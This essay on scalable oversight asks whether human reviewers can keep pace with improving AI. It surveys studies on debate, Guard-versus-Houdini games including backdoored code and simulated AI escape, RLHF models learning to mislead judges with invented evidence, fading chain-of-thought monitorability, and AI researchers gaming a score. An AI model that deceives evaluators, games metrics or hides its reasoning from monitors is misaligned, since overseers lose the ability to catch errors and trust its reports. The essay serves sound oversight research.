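Reviewers who stay trained and attentive may still catch a smaller share of errors every year, because the AI they check can improve faster than they do. AI help would then improve people's judgment, but not fast enough to keep up with the AI.

In this invented example, a reviewer gets better at catching both obvious and subtle errors after a year with a good assistant. During that year, the developer replaces the model with one that makes half as many errors, most of them subtle.

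| Invented figures, per 1,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 (reviewer catches 90%) | 15 (reviewer catches 95%) |
| Subtle errors | 20 (reviewer catches 20%) | 35 (reviewer catches 30%) |
| All errors caught | 76 of 100 | About 25 of 50 |
| Errors missed | 24 | About 25 |

The reviewer now catches half of the errors instead of three-quarters. About as many get through as before, so customers are no worse off if every missed error does the same harm, but they are worse off if subtle errors do more harm, or if the employer sees fewer errors and gives the new model more important work.

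### Which tasks are easier to check than to do

One reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. A reviewer doesn't have to be as capable as the AI to check an answer like this.

How easily a reviewer can check an AI's claim depends on what it claims. If the AI says a program has a bug and supplies an input that triggers it, the reviewer can run the program and see. Confirming that a program has no bugs is much harder, because the reviewer would have to rule out every possible failure. The claim that a model is safe to release is just as hard to confirm.

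Another reply is that better AI also makes better assistants. An assistant can search for a failure that would disprove the claim of safety, and a person can often check each failure it reports. But if it reports none, the person has to decide how strongly that supports the claim. The replies are therefore strongest when an assistant can point to something a person can verify, such as a misquoted source or an input that causes a failure. They answer the objection least well when the result will take years to appear, when the answer depends on weighing many considerations, or when the AI may be hiding something.

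Elasky and colleagues found that an assistant can help even when the judge is much less capable than the debater. In one pair of AI models, the debater solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5%, yet a critic's objections clearly improved the judge's verdicts. Each puzzle asks for a rule that explains several examples. A judge who can't find the rule may still see that a proposed one fails on an example.

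These studies suggest testing whether an AI critic judges better than the human reviewer, and whether the reviewer checks the critic's claims, before relying on it. An organization could run both tests on its own reviewers. It would have to repeat them, because the evidence display in the fact-checking study stopped helping once the raters had improved.

### Four games between stronger and weaker models

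*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. AI models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", usually a more capable model, from evading oversight.

| Game | What happens | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
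| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters' answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a fault in a program, and the Guard inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

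1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins 50% of the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. The formula also covers the objection, since a Guard who gains 200 points while the Houdini gains 400 has improved but wins less often than before.

Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat until it could play at all, rise steadily with general ability, and flatten again once it had mastered the game.

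The results were more encouraging than the objection implies. In Debate and Wargames, more general ability made models better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, it helped both roles, but it helped the villagers, who are the Guards, more. Houdinis gained more than Guards only in Backdoor Code, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models.

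The success rates in the table are still low. They apply to a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from the trends in single games, using whatever number of steps worked best, and did not run the chains themselves.

Their formula implies that a chain helps only if judging is easier than deceiving for models of equal ability. The calculation below assumes that the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. A head start of 400 means that a Guard is rated 400 points higher in the game than an equally capable Houdini.

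| Chance that every step succeeds | One step of 800 points | Two steps of 400 | Four steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Guard has a head start of 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% |

Dividing oversight into more, shorter steps helps if the Guard starts with an advantage, because it can use that advantage at each step. Otherwise, each added step is one more chance to fail. The argument for having each generation of AI help supervise the next therefore depends on the claim that checking is easier than producing.

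Debate's success rate of 51.7% is the highest of the four games, as Elasky and colleagues note, but it is hardly better than guessing. A judge who tossed a coin would be right about half the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games.

These games are weak evidence of how well people would do. Every player was an AI model, and nobody knows where a person would fall on the Chatbot Arena scale. The encouraging trend comes from replacing Guards with more capable ones, while an organization with human overseers keeps the same people and gives them better tools. People also have options the Guards lacked, such as taking another week or refusing to use a system they can't judge. Some tasks were easier than real oversight, since Engels and colleagues say the backdoors were often obvious to humans. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and models trained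 to deceive might have done it better.

### Training for approval

How hard a model is to judge also depends on how its developers train it. Many chatbots learn from human approval. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

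The models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them. The judges earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after this training.

| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Judges' accuracy before training | Judges' accuracy after training |
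|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 57.1% | 41.5% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 points | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 68.7% | 54.3% |

The answers were barely more correct after training, although people approved of them more often. In the first row, judges were then less accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first row's training signal, judges accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

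The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and passed simple tests like those the students wrote, but failed more thorough ones. For programming, the models were trained using the two simplest tests as a substitute for human approval, but passing those tests matched the students' judgments almost as well as the students matched each other.

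The judges' unaided accuracy fell because the answers had changed, not because the judges had lost skill. A measurement of people's unaided judgment therefore applies only to the model whose answers they judged. A company that tests its reviewers on last year's outputs may overestimate how well they will do on this year's.

Wen and colleagues used small models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and their judges had little time and no AI help. But the problem has persisted. The 2026 debate-training experiment described earlier also produced wrong solutions that an AI judge accepted. A method that had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly in another model did no better than chance on these unplanned ones.

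### Training for checkability

Training a model only for correctness can also make its work harder for people to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only right answers. The model got more problems right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

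The researchers, then at OpenAI, tried a method that also rewards solutions for being easy to check:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns from an answer key to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats.

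Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people could judge them as well as they had judged the original model's. This is promising for human oversight because the method used no human ratings of clarity. Solutions that a small model could check were apparently easier for people to check too.

The model trained for legibility as well as correctness got fewer answers right than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax". A developer in close competition has a reason not to accept it. The researchers suggest avoiding the loss by letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate solution for others to check.

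The method also depended on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything, and when the two were equal, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have made the method work in both cases. The method also needs an answer key, which developers lack for the questions that are hardest to oversee.

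Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a newer method that needs no answer key. It rewards a model for written reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. Their team tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three. The summary reports results for automated monitors, so it is unclear whether people would also find the reasoning easier to judge.

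### The decline of visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a new opportunity for safety, because people and automated monitors can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that the opportunity was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

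The outlook still seemed good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported less encouraging findings. Models that had learned more from their initial training on text could solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and later stages of training could give models more control over what they wrote. The researchers expect reasoning text to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

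In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports the same trend in its tests of models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

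In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. Seven months later, AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

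If models write down less of their reasoning, people reading it alone may not lose much, because they were already poor at working out which steps had mattered. The effect on AI assistants is greater. Developers commonly use one model to read another's reasoning and report problems to a person, and with less reasoning to read, even a more capable assistant has less evidence to use. This weakens the argument that better AI makes better assistants. Problems beyond the 40-minute level may still force a model to write down its steps, but that limit has risen quickly.

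### Certainty without understanding

In mathematics, people can use a proof checker to be sure of a result without following its proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results it has already accepted. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, and AI can now do much of that work. A harder proof takes the computer longer to check but requires no more skill from the person relying on it, so human judgment can keep pace with an AI of any ability on this task.

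A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone defines a type of number so strictly that no number qualifies, every statement about all such numbers is true, and a checker will accept a proof of it. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so the person has much less to check.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, sometimes for decades, until a student could learn it from a textbook. They argue that producing "true/false"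 statements rapidly could replace this work instead of contributing to it.

The signatories extend the argument to other professions. Years of training have produced both answers and people who understand a subject and can ask new questions about it. If AI supplies the answers, employers and universities may no longer see a reason to train people.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen accepts that understanding is what matters, but argues that mathematicians' idea of it has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that mathematicians could work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they do with each other's.

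Both sides want people to understand the results, but they disagree about whether people will do so after the AI has finished. Nguyen's example supports the medallists in one respect. People wrote the classification, so each part had at least one author who understood it when it was new. When an AI writes a proof, there may be no one who understands it at first, and someone has to find the time and a reason to study it.

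### Fields without a proof checker

Even in mathematics, experts still read many proofs themselves. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. The best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven at a total cost of $36. Thirty experts then spent two days grading the solutions for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. There were at most 50 solutions, so each took at least 1.2 expert-days. Checking can therefore be easier than solving and still cost far more than the AI's work, because few people can do it and their time is expensive. The solutions were also generally badly written, and a third of the best system's responses received negative average scores.

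Most fields have nothing like a proof checker, which lets mathematicians be certain that a theorem is true even if they don't understand its proof. When officials review a safety plan or doctors review a treatment guideline, they find mistakes by understanding the subject. Safety reviewers who stop understanding the plans they approve therefore lose both insight and their means of telling good plans from bad ones.

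A numerical score can sometimes take the place of a proof checker. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude did research on overseeing AI. Their task was to train a strong model using only the guidance of a much weaker one, which stood in for human overseers. The score was

(result − weak model's performance) / (best possible performance − weak model's performance).

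A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full potential. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week of adapting earlier methods. The copies of Claude scored 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

Some of their methods earned high scores without solving the problem. On mathematics tasks, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a task that asked whether a piece of code was correct, another copy simply ran the code. Anthropic's researchers were able to find and disqualify these tricks because they knew what the experiment was for and could follow what the AI had done. A proof checker can't be tricked in this way as long as the statement being proved is the right one, because it accepts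 only valid proofs.

The researchers also tested the two best methods on new tasks. One scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Despite the original score of 0.97, the best method produced no statistically significant improvement when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems.

Anthropic concludes that the hardest part of research done by AI may become evaluating ideas instead of producing them. It wants people to inspect both the results and the methods, and to use tests that the AI can't tamper with. Its researchers could still interpret what the copies of Claude had done, but they warn that later systems might produce an "alien science" that people can't verify. Testing a method on new tasks would still reveal failures on those tasks, but choosing the right tasks requires people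 who understand the method.
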